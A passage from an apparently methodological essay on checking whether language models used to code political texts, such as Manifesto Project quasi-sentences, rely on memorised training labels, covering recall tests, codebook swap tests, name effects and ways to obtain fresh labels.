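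Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods compute a score from the text's probability under the model, sometimes adjusted for how predictable the text is to another model or how well it compresses. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method rates a text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. No method reached 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

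Part of the reason is that developers train models on enormous amounts of text and use most of it about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Text outside the training data also overlaps with text inside it. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages appeared in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported better results, but they had often taken their unseen texts from after the training cut-off. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia articles, AUC rose as high as 0.796. The methods were largely detecting the age of the text, since newer articles contain new names and topics. This also casts doubt on Li's recent baseline. A comparison of old and new manifestos would have the same flaw, because a 2026 manifesto discusses events that happened after the older ones were written.

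Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference methods do work on LLMs when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. This requirement is not much of a restriction for validators, who usually care about a whole dataset. Stronger methods compare the model with many others trained on known data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this for models of up to 1 billion parameters, but few social scientists could afford to train so many models.

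### Completing the rows of a table

Tests for tables come closest to what a validator needs, because a row often includes the label. Bordt and colleagues use four:

- In the header test, the model gets the first few rows of the file and has to continue it.
- In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place and has to write the next one.
- In the feature completion test, it gets one row with a nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and has to supply the value.
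- In the first token test, it has to give only the beginning of the next row, and the tester compares its success rate with that of always guessing the commonest value.

They found clear evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the opening rows of every popular dataset they tried, probably because so many online tutorials print them. The models had memorised much more of some datasets. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), reports that GPT-4 completed 125 of 136 rows from Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, and GPT-3.5 completed 35. For two other popular datasets, the models could reproduce the opening rows but not random ones, so a header test alone would have exaggerated how much of those two they had memorised.

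The memorised rows affected performance. GPT-4 correctly predicted whether Titanic passengers survived 96% of the time with the original data, and 82% after Bordt and colleagues slightly changed some digits and obscured the names and identifiers. On datasets with no sign of memorisation, such changes made no significant difference.

The feature completion test would suit the Manifesto Project's party-level table. The tester could give the model a row's country, party, election date and some of its percentages, and ask for the figure in the per501 column. A correct answer to several decimal places would be hard to explain by general knowledge of the party. The tester should leave out several percentages, because the shares in a row add up to about 100 and the model could work out a single missing one by subtraction.

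### Searching the training data

If a model's training data are public, researchers can search them for a dataset instead of inferring exposure from the model's behaviour. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Confabulation* to find historical documents that the open model OLMo-2 had never trained on. They searched OLMo-2's entire public training data for every sentence in a collection of 20,686 documents on Black history and thought. They treated a document as seen if its sentences produced at least 100 exact matches, and about 21% of the documents met that threshold.

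OLMo-2 was then tested on 1,000 documents, continuing each from its first 20 sentences. Its continuations were slightly more similar to the real text for documents marked as seen (0.301 on average) than for the others (0.278). The difference is in the expected direction but small, so the model seems able to reproduce little of most of what it saw.

The threshold of 100 matches is crude. A 60-sentence document that appears once in the training data would produce only 60 matches and count as unseen, while a long document full of common short sentences could count as seen. On average, the documents marked as seen were about three and a half times as long as the others.

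Searching for exact sentences also misses copies with small differences. Singh and colleagues compared ways of matching short token sequences instead, and found that requiring sequences longer than eight tokens, or ignoring those that occur only a few times, missed contamination that affected scores. Measuring the longest single match in an item worked better than adding up all the matching fragments, which may come from unrelated documents.

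Searching a model's training data for each quasi-sentence and its code would be the most direct test of whether the model was trained on the Manifesto Corpus's labels or only on its text. The search has to cover data from later training as well as pretraining, and allow for differences in format, such as a file that lists the codes in a separate column.

### Asking for a code without the sentence

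This test and the next are hypothetical designs with invented numbers, not published studies. The published test most similar to this one is the first token test.

The tester picks 200 quasi-sentences at random from many manifestos. For each one, the tester gives the model the party, the country, the election date and the quasi-sentence's number within the manifesto, and asks for its three-digit code. The prompt doesn't include the sentence itself, and web search is off, so any correct answer must come from memory or guessing.

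Suppose the commonest code accounts for 10% of the statements. A model that always gave that code would expect 200 × 0.10 = 20 hits. The probability of k or more hits by such guessing is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, i) × 0.10^i × 0.90^(200 − i), summed from i = k to 200.

For 27 hits this is about 7% and for 28 about 4%, so at the usual 5% level the tester would need at least 28. A result of 44 hits would have a probability of less than one in a million. If the model can recall some codes from these details and guesses the commonest code for the rest, the chance of reaching 28 depends on how many it can recall:

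| Share of codes recalled | Expected hits | Chance of at least 28 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4% |
| 2% | 24 | 20% |
| 5% | 29 | 61% |
| 10% | 38 | 97% |

The 10% baseline is too low for a model that has learned something about parties. Such a model could answer 501 for every Green manifesto and 504 for every social democratic one. If that strategy were right 18% of the time, it would produce about 36 hits. The binomial test would then give p < 0.001, which would look like strong evidence of memory even though the model had memorised no codes.

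A better baseline uses the model's own answers. If it answers 501 for a sentence in a manifesto where 18% of the statements have that code, the chance of a hit without recall of that sentence is 0.18. Adding these chances over the 200 trials gives the expected number of hits. A stricter baseline would calculate the percentage from nearby sentences only, since a model might have learned that a manifesto opens with the economy and turns to the environment later.

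The prompt leaves out the coded sentence, and no baseline can fix this weakness. A model that had memorised the code would probably have learned it next to the sentence, so the sentence is the best cue for recalling it. Success would be strong evidence of memorisation, but failure would be almost uninformative, because the model could still recall the code when it reads the text in an ordinary validation.

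### Looking for reproduced mistakes

A better design shows the model the sentence but uses items for which recalling the published code and coding correctly give different answers. The tester looks for quasi-sentences whose published code breaks the codebook's written rules, such as a plain promise to clean up rivers that was coded as welfare expansion. To find them, experts who haven't seen the published codes label a large sample, using the surrounding text and the edition of the instructions that the original coder used. The tester keeps the sentences to which all the experts give the same code and for which the codebook clearly rules out the published one.

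The model then codes these sentences as usual, from the text and the codebook. It will usually give the experts' code if it applies the rules, but it will repeat the mistake if it recalls the label.

A model can make the same mistake as a coder without having memorised it, so the tester needs a comparison group of sentences with the same kinds of mistake, from manifestos whose codes were published after the model's training cut-off. Suppose the model gives the published wrong code for 21 of 100 older sentences and 7 of 100 newer ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With the recall formula, the share of labels recalled and used is (0.21 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.15.

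This test checks for memory of the labels themselves and measures its effect on the annotation task. It takes a lot of expert time, because clear mistakes may be scarce and the experts have to read many correctly coded sentences to find 100. The 15% figure strictly applies only to miscoded sentences, which may be easier or harder to memorise than ordinary ones. A model might also use a memorised label when the sentence is ambiguous but follow the codebook when the rules are clear, in which case the test would understate its reliance on memory.

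### Why a negative result doesn't clear a dataset

Bordt and colleagues say that a model's success on their tests is definitive evidence of memorisation, but that little is known about how often the tests miss it. Oren and colleagues likewise say that failing to find a statistically significant preference for the published order isn't direct evidence that the model never trained on the file.

How much a negative result should reassure a validator depends on the test's sensitivity. Suppose the validator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has memorised a substantial share of the labels, and the test gives false alarms 5% of the time. If it detects only 30% of real cases, a negative result lowers the suspicion to

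(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16.

If it detects 95% of them, the suspicion falls to about 1%.

Running several tests helps only if they don't all miss the same cases. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used three tests (a perplexity measure, the row-order test and the hidden-option test) on 14 models to find benchmarks that each model had not trained on. This is a reasonable screen, but all three tests can miss a benchmark that appeared only once or twice in the training data.

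A validator can estimate a recall test's sensitivity by training an open model on some coded sentences and checking whether the test detects them. Trying the test on a dataset that the model is known to have memorised, such as Iris, is easier. But a test that detects memorisation of Iris, which has many copies online, may still miss a manifesto whose codes appeared only twice in the training data.

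## Does the model follow the codebook or fall back on what it already knows?

Codebook tests keep the coding task but change the prompt, whereas recall tests check what a model can reproduce without coding anything. The tester renames the categories, swaps their definitions, deletes parts of the codebook or masks names in the text, and checks whether the model's answers change as they should. A label memorised in training can't depend on what a researcher later writes in the prompt. If the definitions change and the answer doesn't, something other than the definitions probably produced the answer.

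A model that falls back on what it already knows may be using the ordinary meaning of a category's name, which can differ from the codebook's definition, rather than a memorised label. Human coders tend to ask when a definition leaves a case open, but Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* (2026) that an LLM can "fail silently" by returning a plausible label based on what it learned about the category in training.

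### Halterman and Keith's seven tests

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose seven tests. Four need no reference labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to code:

- The model should answer only with labels that the codebook contains.
- Given a definition copied from the codebook, it should return the matching label.
- Given one of the codebook's own examples, it should do the same.
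- Its answers should stay the same when the categories appear in a different order.

The other three tests need reference labels. In the first, the tester adds a rule that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should drop the label when both are present and keep it in the other three combinations. In the second, the tester replaces the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1. In the third, the tester shuffles the real names among the definitions.

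Halterman and Keith ran these tests only on their Pakistani violence data. Three of the four models could match copied definitions and examples to their labels, but all four changed some answers when the categories were reordered. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two they tested further, did poorly on the elephant test and scored lower with neutral or shuffled label names.

Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook. Removing parts of the codebook lowered this to 0.29 with names alone and 0.20 with names and definitions, so including the definitions reduced performance, at least in that stripped-down prompt.

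On the Manifesto data, they measured ordinary accuracy and read a sample of the output. F1 was between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on the model and the format of the codebook. They judged that 11% of 62 answers by Mistral-7B were correct and 45% broke the instructions, mostly because the model gave several labels or invented one. For a statement in favour of education spending, it gave the welfare label and added "(or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the codebook explicitly excludes education from welfare. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on about 8,000 human-labelled statements raised its F1 to 0.38.

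In a later study, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, the same model did as well without fine-tuning, with an F1 of about 0.4. That study gave the model at most 49 categories instead of 142 codebook entries and scored only statements in those categories. Halterman and Keith had cited the model's low score on manifestos as a reason to doubt contamination. Difficulty with a very long prompt now seems to explain much of that low score, and it could also have kept the model from using labels it remembered.

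Mishra and colleagues tested models on the manifesto statements with and without the category definitions. When the prompt already listed all 49 category names, adding the definitions made no detectable difference to Mistral-7B's F1. It raised the F1 of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B by 0.03 on the test set and by a statistically uncertain 0.02 on the development set. On the Pakistani data, the definitions raised F1 by 0.10 or more for both models. A validator who saw only the manifesto scores couldn't tell whether either model had made much use of the codebook.

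### Swapping the definitions

Swapping two definitions makes the codebook and the category names point to different answers. Suppose a party promises to clean up its country's rivers, and the human coder chose environmental protection, named ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE in this prompt. The tester swaps two definitions, so that the one about protecting nature appears under WELFARE_POSITIVE and the one about social services appears under ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE. A model that applies the codebook as written should now answer WELFARE_POSITIVE. The table compares this with the neutral-name test, assuming that LABEL_2 is the name given there to the definition about nature.

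| What the answer depends on | Neutral names | Swapped definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions | LABEL_2 | WELFARE_POSITIVE |
| The ordinary meaning of the names | A guess | ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE |
| A memorised code, used directly | A guess | ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE |
| A memorised code, matched to a definition | LABEL_2 | WELFARE_POSITIVE |

The last row is a problem for both tests. A capable model could recall that the sentence was labelled environmental protection, match that label to the definition that fits, and return whatever name now appears above that definition. It would pass both tests while relying on a memorised label.

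Mishra and colleagues moved every definition at once. If ℓ(j) is the original name of category j, its definition gets the name ℓ(π(j)), where π is a rearrangement that leaves no category in place. For a text that the human coder put in category j, the answer ℓ(π(j)) follows the new definition and ℓ(j) keeps the original label. Any other valid name matches neither. They had Mistral-7B code 1,000 texts from each of three datasets under ten such rearrangements:

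| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking label names at random would match the new definitions 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, and Mistral-7B followed them about as often. On manifestos, it kept the original label about nine times as often as it followed the new definition. But its F1 on manifestos is only about 0.4 even with the real definitions. A model using the new codebook would therefore still have misread many statements, so the 3.24% rate of following the new definitions shouldn't be judged against 100%.

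The large share of answers that matched neither mapping suggests that the scrambled definitions had some effect, though they seem to have disrupted the model's answers more than they redirected them. This may help explain why performance dropped when Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped or corrupted the definitions in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*. They conclude from the drop that models rely heavily on definitions. The drop is evidence that definitions influence the answers, but a model can lose accuracy under wrong definitions without applying them.

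A larger model didn't solve the problem on manifestos. In a smaller run with 200 texts and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases on each of the other two datasets but never on the manifestos, where it kept the original label 49.5% of the time. The model is from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same test on today's leading commercial models.

### Training on the human labels

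Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on human-labelled texts from each dataset and repeated the test. Their results, in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero:

| Model and dataset | Change in following the new definition | Change in keeping the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | −3.9* | +10.8* |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | −0.2 | +29.4* |
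| Mistral-7B, manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US protests | −3.0* | +9.9* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Pakistan | +1.2 | +19.0* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manifestos | +2.0* | +4.6* |

Fine-tuning also improved ordinary accuracy in all six cases. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the models had learned to apply the codebook better, when they had mostly learned to reproduce how earlier coders used the labels. This is harmless while the codebook stays the same, but if the researcher later revises a definition, the fine-tuned model may keep applying the old one.

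The fine-tuning results also matter for contamination. Apart from a small number of duplicates, the test texts were not in the fine-tuning set, so the models can't have learned to keep those labels by memorising them. They learned a general tendency from other texts in the same dataset. A model that had trained on part of the Manifesto Corpus could acquire the same tendency and fail a swap test on sentences whose codes it had never seen.

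### Labelled examples in the prompt

Researchers often add coded examples to the prompt, and these can override the codebook's definitions. For each manifesto statement, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the eight most similar labelled statements from the training set. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the test set from 0.404 to 0.551. A simple program that ignored the codebook and returned the most common label among the same eight statements scored 0.515, which is about three quarters of the way from 0.404 to 0.551.

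In one case, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru says that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human coder labelled this "market regulation", but Mistral-7B chose "economic growth", the label of the most similar example.

Some of the improvement came from statements in the same manifesto. When Mishra and colleagues excluded those, F1 fell to 0.483, losing nearly half the gain. A new corpus has no coded sentences from the same document unless the researcher codes some, so a validation score that depends on them would be too high even if the model had never trained on the dataset.

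Mishra and colleagues tested how strongly the examples influence a model's answers by swapping the welfare and environment labels on the retrieved example statements and changing nothing else. Without a codebook in the prompt, Mistral-7B switched 45% of its test-set answers in those two categories from one to the other, and Llama-3.3-70B switched 71%. With the original codebook in the prompt, the figures fell to 26% and 9%. The larger model was evidently using something in the codebook, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the definitions from that of the category names listed with them.

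Models can also learn an arbitrary scheme if the examples demonstrate it. On the manifesto test set, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new scheme was 0.021 when every definition had a new name but the examples kept their old labels, and 0.485 when the examples used the new names too. The model can therefore use a familiar word for something else, even though it almost entirely failed to do so when only the definitions were renamed.

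### Neutral names

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, ran codebook tests on news reports in which one political actor does something to another. The 15 categories depend on details that their names don't reveal. A dissident who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is coded as threatening them, one who carries it out as protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations as yielding.

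Here the definitions clearly helped. The average F1 of four small open models rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. The models could also work without familiar category names. With the short definitions, they labelled 61% of a test sample correctly under the real names and had an F1 of 0.57 under neutral ones. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but they are similar enough for these results to suggest a small loss. When the prompt had examples but no definitions, F1 with neutral names was only 0.15.

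When the label names were shuffled, F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19 in every version of the prompt. For example, the definition of a threat was now labelled AID, but a model given a text about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree still answered THREATEN. Together, the two results most likely mean that these models can use definitions but follow the familiar name when the name and definition conflict.

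He and colleagues point out a flaw in how they ran the shuffled test. They renamed the entries but left the old names in the general instructions, some definitions and the examples of a correct answer. The prompt therefore contradicted itself, so a model's use of the old meaning was not simply a failure to follow instructions. Anyone who runs this test should replace every mention of a name, including those in other categories' definitions.

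Reversing the order of the categories, which doesn't have this flaw, changed 21% of the answers with the fullest codebook. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A validator who checks only overall accuracy would miss this instability.

### Competing definitions and current models

No researcher would use a swapped codebook in earnest. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on newer models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5). They took competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, from published datasets and studies, and had each model label the same texts under each definition. Their measure, definition sensitivity, is the share of texts whose label differs between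 two definitions, averaged over all pairs.

Labels can also change because of wording alone, so Mamaev and colleagues paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules. They call the share of labels that changed as a result the "paraphrase floor". Definition sensitivity exceeded this floor for every concept and model, ranging from 1.8 to 7.0 times as high. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, revised its own definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. Even switching from the old definition to the new one changed the labels, lowering the share of texts that counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

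This is good evidence that definitions affect what current models do, and the results from Mistral-7B shouldn't be generalised to them. It is weaker evidence that the models apply the definitions correctly. If two definitions should produce different labels for 30% of the texts and a model changes its label on 12%, the definitions affect its labels, but it still misses much of the difference between them. Measuring how much it misses would require human labels under both definitions.

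High sensitivity can also be an artefact. The highest figure, 61% for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, came from definitions that depend on information the short texts didn't contain, such as how a news outlet works. With five of the six fake-news prompts, the model gave nearly every text the same label, so switching definitions often changed almost all the labels.

An older group of models was harder to steer. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on datasets of toxic comments. When a model given only the task's name mislabelled a comment, adding definitions or examples corrected the error 34.8% of the time. Definitions borrowed from a different dataset changed the labels without lowering the models' stated confidence, so a validator can't rely on that confidence to detect a wrong definition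 in the prompt.

Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset). Accuracy was not positively related to any of three measures of how well the models could continue the dataset's texts from memory. On these public datasets, the fit between a model's existing concept and the codebook therefore seems to explain more of the difference between models than memorised text does. However, the text measures, like most recall tests, don't cover memorised labels.

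### Famous names

Sometimes the model's background knowledge is about the person or party in the text, not the category. Wang and Song tested this by giving an LLM short texts about an ordinary person who shares a celebrity's name. They paired each of 995 public figures' names with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name. The texts were otherwise identical, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

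Some texts gave a celebrity's name to a person whose details conflicted with the celebrity's, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each recognised at least 93% of the famous names, but under the standard instructions they never chose the remembered fact over the text.

Other texts left the facts out, so the correct answer was that they were not stated. Claude and Gemini gave that answer every time for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's details more often than with the invented names, by 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age bracket and 6.8 for country. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when told only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden.

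Of the 359 labels the model supplied in this way, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a validator who checked them against an encyclopaedia would find few errors. Human coders who recognised the name might make the same mistake of relying on what they already knew. Pressure made the problem worse. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project raised the occupation effect by 8.7 points, and a promised bonus for giving a specific answer raised it by 12.4.

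Masking the names removed the effect completely, as did a sentence reminding the model that the person might only share a name with someone famous. But the reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna less likely to infer gender from pronouns, and its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%, compared with 100% when the names were masked.

Masking was easy here because Wang and Song had written the texts and each contained an obvious name to remove. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from manifestos, but a model may still recognise a manifesto from the party's leader, slogans, country and favourite policies. A tester can also attribute the same sentence to different parties. If the model codes "We owe this to our children" as environmental only when the prompt attributes it to a Green party, it is using the party as well as the sentence to choose the code. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because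 human coders also know which manifesto they are reading, and the surrounding text may settle the meaning.

### What failing or passing a codebook test means

A model that keeps the original label after a swap may have memorised it, but a model can also do this without having memorised any labels. Halterman and Keith got the Pakistani violence dataset directly from its creators because it wasn't available online, so Mistral-7B is unlikely to have trained on its labels. It still kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. The category names and a general idea of what they mean are enough to produce that result.

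When Mistral-7B's answer matched one of the two mappings, it matched the original 62% of the time for the Pakistani data, 84% for the US protests and 90% for the manifestos. Memorisation could explain this order, since the labels for the US protests and the manifestos are online. But the datasets also differ in how many categories they have and how informative the category names are, so the comparison can't show whether memorisation played a part.

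Comparing manifestos coded before the training cut-off with those coded after it, as in the test for reproduced mistakes, would also help. "Environmentalism" has the same ordinary meaning in both groups, so if the groups were equally difficult and the model kept the original label clearly more often for the older manifestos, category names would be a poor explanation for the difference.

A model that passes a test of whether it follows the codebook may still be inaccurate on new texts. The models tested by He and colleagues did fairly well when neutral names replaced the real ones, but they got almost 40% of the answers wrong with the real names. A model might follow every change to the Manifesto Project's codebook and misread the cautiously worded compromises in a coalition agreement. The validator therefore has to measure accuracy on texts like those in the target corpus as well.

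Passing a swap test doesn't rule out reliance on memory either. When a remembered fact conflicted with the text, GPT-5.6 Luna never chose the fact under standard instructions, but it did use remembered facts when the text didn't give the answer. If a model treats memorised codes in the same way, a swap test made up of clear-cut statements won't detect the reliance on memory, so the tester should include some statements with more than one defensible code.

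## How can a validator obtain labels the model has not seen?

Recall tests and codebook tests can reveal that a model relies on memorised labels, but they don't show how accurately it would code without them. Measuring that takes fresh labels, which are reference labels that cannot have been in the model's training data. A validator can look for them in four main places:

| Source of labels | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
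|---|---|---|
| A hand-coded random sample of the target corpus | Label exposure, and any difference between the validation texts and the target corpus | The coders' own mistakes, and small numbers in rare categories |
| Existing labels that nobody has released | Label exposure, if the labels really stayed private | Text exposure, and whether the task resembles the researcher's own |
| Newly coded texts from after the training cut-off | Exposure to both texts and labels | Web search, later rounds of training, and topics the model knows less about |
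| Public texts recoded under a new codebook | Direct reuse of the published labels | Text exposure, and published labels that translate into the new categories |

### Hand-coding part of the target corpus

The most direct solution is to hand-code a random sample of the target corpus, which the correction methods also need. The drawback is the amount of work involved. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) recommends that at least two subject experts code between 250 and 1,250 random texts, using the same codebook as the model. If the model is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about five percentage points with 250 texts and about two with 1,250.

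Those margins are for overall accuracy. With the Manifesto Project's 56 categories, a sample of 250 quasi-sentences would contain only four or five from the average category. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026), three coders labelled 1,037 sentences from European Parliament speeches to find out whether politicians present the impacts of climate change as near or distant. Only 10.8% of the sentences mentioned environmental impacts, and about 40% of those were about specific ones, which left roughly 45 sentences for answering the question. A researcher can get more examples of a rare category by oversampling texts that look relevant, as long as the analysis accounts for each text's chance of selection.

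*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* mentions a cheaper option: a strong LLM proposes the labels and people check them. This gives up some of the independence that makes fresh labels useful, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions. The model being validated may also make the same mistakes as the LLM that proposed the labels, so its agreement with the checked labels could be too high.

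Fresh labels can also produce an inflated score if the researcher keeps rewriting the prompt until the model does well on them. McLaren and colleagues recommend either reporting the final result on labels not used in those revisions, or giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged.

### Labels that nobody has released

Pangakis and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. Labelling new texts for all of them would have taken too much work, so they reused human labels from 11 published social science articles, choosing datasets that were in password-protected archives or that they could get directly from the original researchers. This gave them 27 yes-or-no tasks on material including congressional speeches, tweets about scientific papers, Syrian death records and survey answers. They based GPT-4's instructions on the original codebooks where they could, refined the prompts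 on one set of texts and measured performance on another.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4's precision or recall was below 0.5. Even within one collection of political speeches, its F1 was 0.26 on one question and 0.81 on another.

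Pangakis and Wolken (2024) suggest in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a later version of the study, that GPT-4 may have done worse than in earlier research because it couldn't have memorised these labels. That is possible, but the earlier research used different tasks. Some of the 27 categories were rare, which lowers precision even for a good coder, and GPT-4 also did badly where the human coders had often disagreed. Showing that memorisation made the difference would require comparing performance on the same task with and without exposure to the labels.

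GPT-4's results, like those of Nakamura and colleagues, show that an LLM can often code text well without having memorised the labels. GPT-4 did well, for example, at sorting sentences from party manifestos by whether they were about the past, the present or the future.

Labels kept behind a password may still have reached a model's training data. Pangakis and Wolken accept that GPT-4 may have trained on the texts, but say that the labels are "certainly not in the pretraining data". That is too confident, because a password, like the Manifesto Project's registration requirement, stops most crawlers but doesn't stop a person from reposting the file. Dataverse, which Pangakis and Wolken give as an example of a protected archive, also hosts many files that anyone can download.

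A better argument is that GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021 and seven of the 11 articles came out in 2022 or later, so most of the labels were probably not online in any form when OpenAI collected the data. This argument doesn't apply to a model trained in 2026.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, again used labels from password-protected archives, this time for 14 tasks. They tested whether researchers could train small, cheap classifiers on GPT-4's labels instead of human ones. GPT-4 had a median F1 of 0.59. BERT, a small model, also reached 0.59 after training on 1,000 of GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.62 after training on 1,000 human labels.

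Contamination would have undermined this comparison. If GPT-4 had memorised the human labels, the classifiers trained on its output would in effect have learned from human labels too. They would have looked like a good substitute on these datasets but performed worse for researchers whose data had no human labels for GPT-4 to have memorised.

### Texts from after the training cut-off

Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, collected 900 tweets that members of the US Congress had posted between 3 January and 1 May 2023, well after GPT-4's pretraining data ended. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, used the same tweets to test whether LLMs can place texts on a left–right scale. In November 2023 they had 597 people each rate 30 tweets without knowing who had written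 them. Nearly every tweet received about 20 ratings, and they used the average as its reference score. The ratings cost £1,626, compared with about $1.50 for GPT-4's scores.

The tweets are newer than GPT-4's training data, but Le Mens and Gallego also tested many other models. The argument from the cut-off covers only some of them:

| Model | Training data end | Tweets newer than that? | Ratings newer than that? | Correlation with the ratings |
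|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | Yes | Yes | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | Partly | Yes | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | No | Yes | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | December 2023 | No | No | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 (uncertain) | No | No | 0.90 |

Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo certainly finished pretraining before the tweets were posted. The others could have trained on the tweets, but probably not on the ratings, because GPT-4o's training data end before the ratings existed and GPT-4 Turbo's end only about a month after.

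GPT-4 Turbo has the highest correlation in the table. It may rate tweets more accurately than GPT-4, or it may have benefited from exposure to these tweets. It also scored only 469 of the 899 tweets with usable ratings and treated the rest as not political, whereas GPT-4 scored 614. The two correlations are therefore based on different sets of tweets.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.90 is the more useful figure, because the model can't have memorised either the tweets or their ratings. It slightly overstates how well the model rates tweets, however, since a model can do well across all the tweets mainly by telling Democrats from Republicans. Within each party, GPT-4's correlation fell to just under 0.7, partly because the human ratings were also less consistent there.

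A stated cut-off usually refers to pretraining, and developers may add newer material in later training. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in this study dates from January 2024, more than two years after its stated cut-off. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on a few hundred rated tweets in that time, but the cut-off alone doesn't rule it out.

Le Mens and Gallego also scored 18 British manifestos on economic and social policy, sentence by sentence, and averaged the results. The best models' scores again correlated above 0.90 with the experts' codings. Here the training cut-off does not rule out contamination, because the expert codings come from a 2016 article by Kenneth Benoit and colleagues on crowd-sourced text analysis. Le Mens and Gallego downloaded the codings and the manifesto sentences from a public GitHub page, so every model in the study could have trained on both.

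GPT-4's success on the tweets makes the manifesto results more believable, because it shows that an LLM can place political texts without memorised labels. But the two tests have little in common. The tweet test compares scores for single tweets with ordinary people's impressions, while the manifesto test compares averages over whole manifestos with expert codings. Averaging removes a lot of random error, and it is not hard to put 18 manifestos from three well-known parties in roughly the right order. Memory could therefore have helped somewhat with the manifestos even if the two tests produce similar correlations.

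### A new codebook for old texts

A validator can also recode public texts under a codebook that nobody has applied to them. Sorting manifesto sentences by past, present and future is a good example, because knowing that a sentence has code 501 barely helps in deciding whether it is about the future.

The new categories have to differ in substance from the old ones, so merging or renaming the old ones isn't enough. One task in McLaren and colleagues' study is to sort New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight broad topics, which an earlier research team had made by merging 44 of the Manifesto Project's categories. A model that had memorised a text's detailed code could work out the broad topic from the code's first digit alone.

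A more basic limitation is that this approach validates only the new codebook. A model's accuracy at recognising statements about the future is weak evidence of its accuracy with the Manifesto Project's 56 policy categories. A researcher who wants to use those categories has to find texts without public codes, or recode some of the old texts and compare.

### Comparing old and new texts

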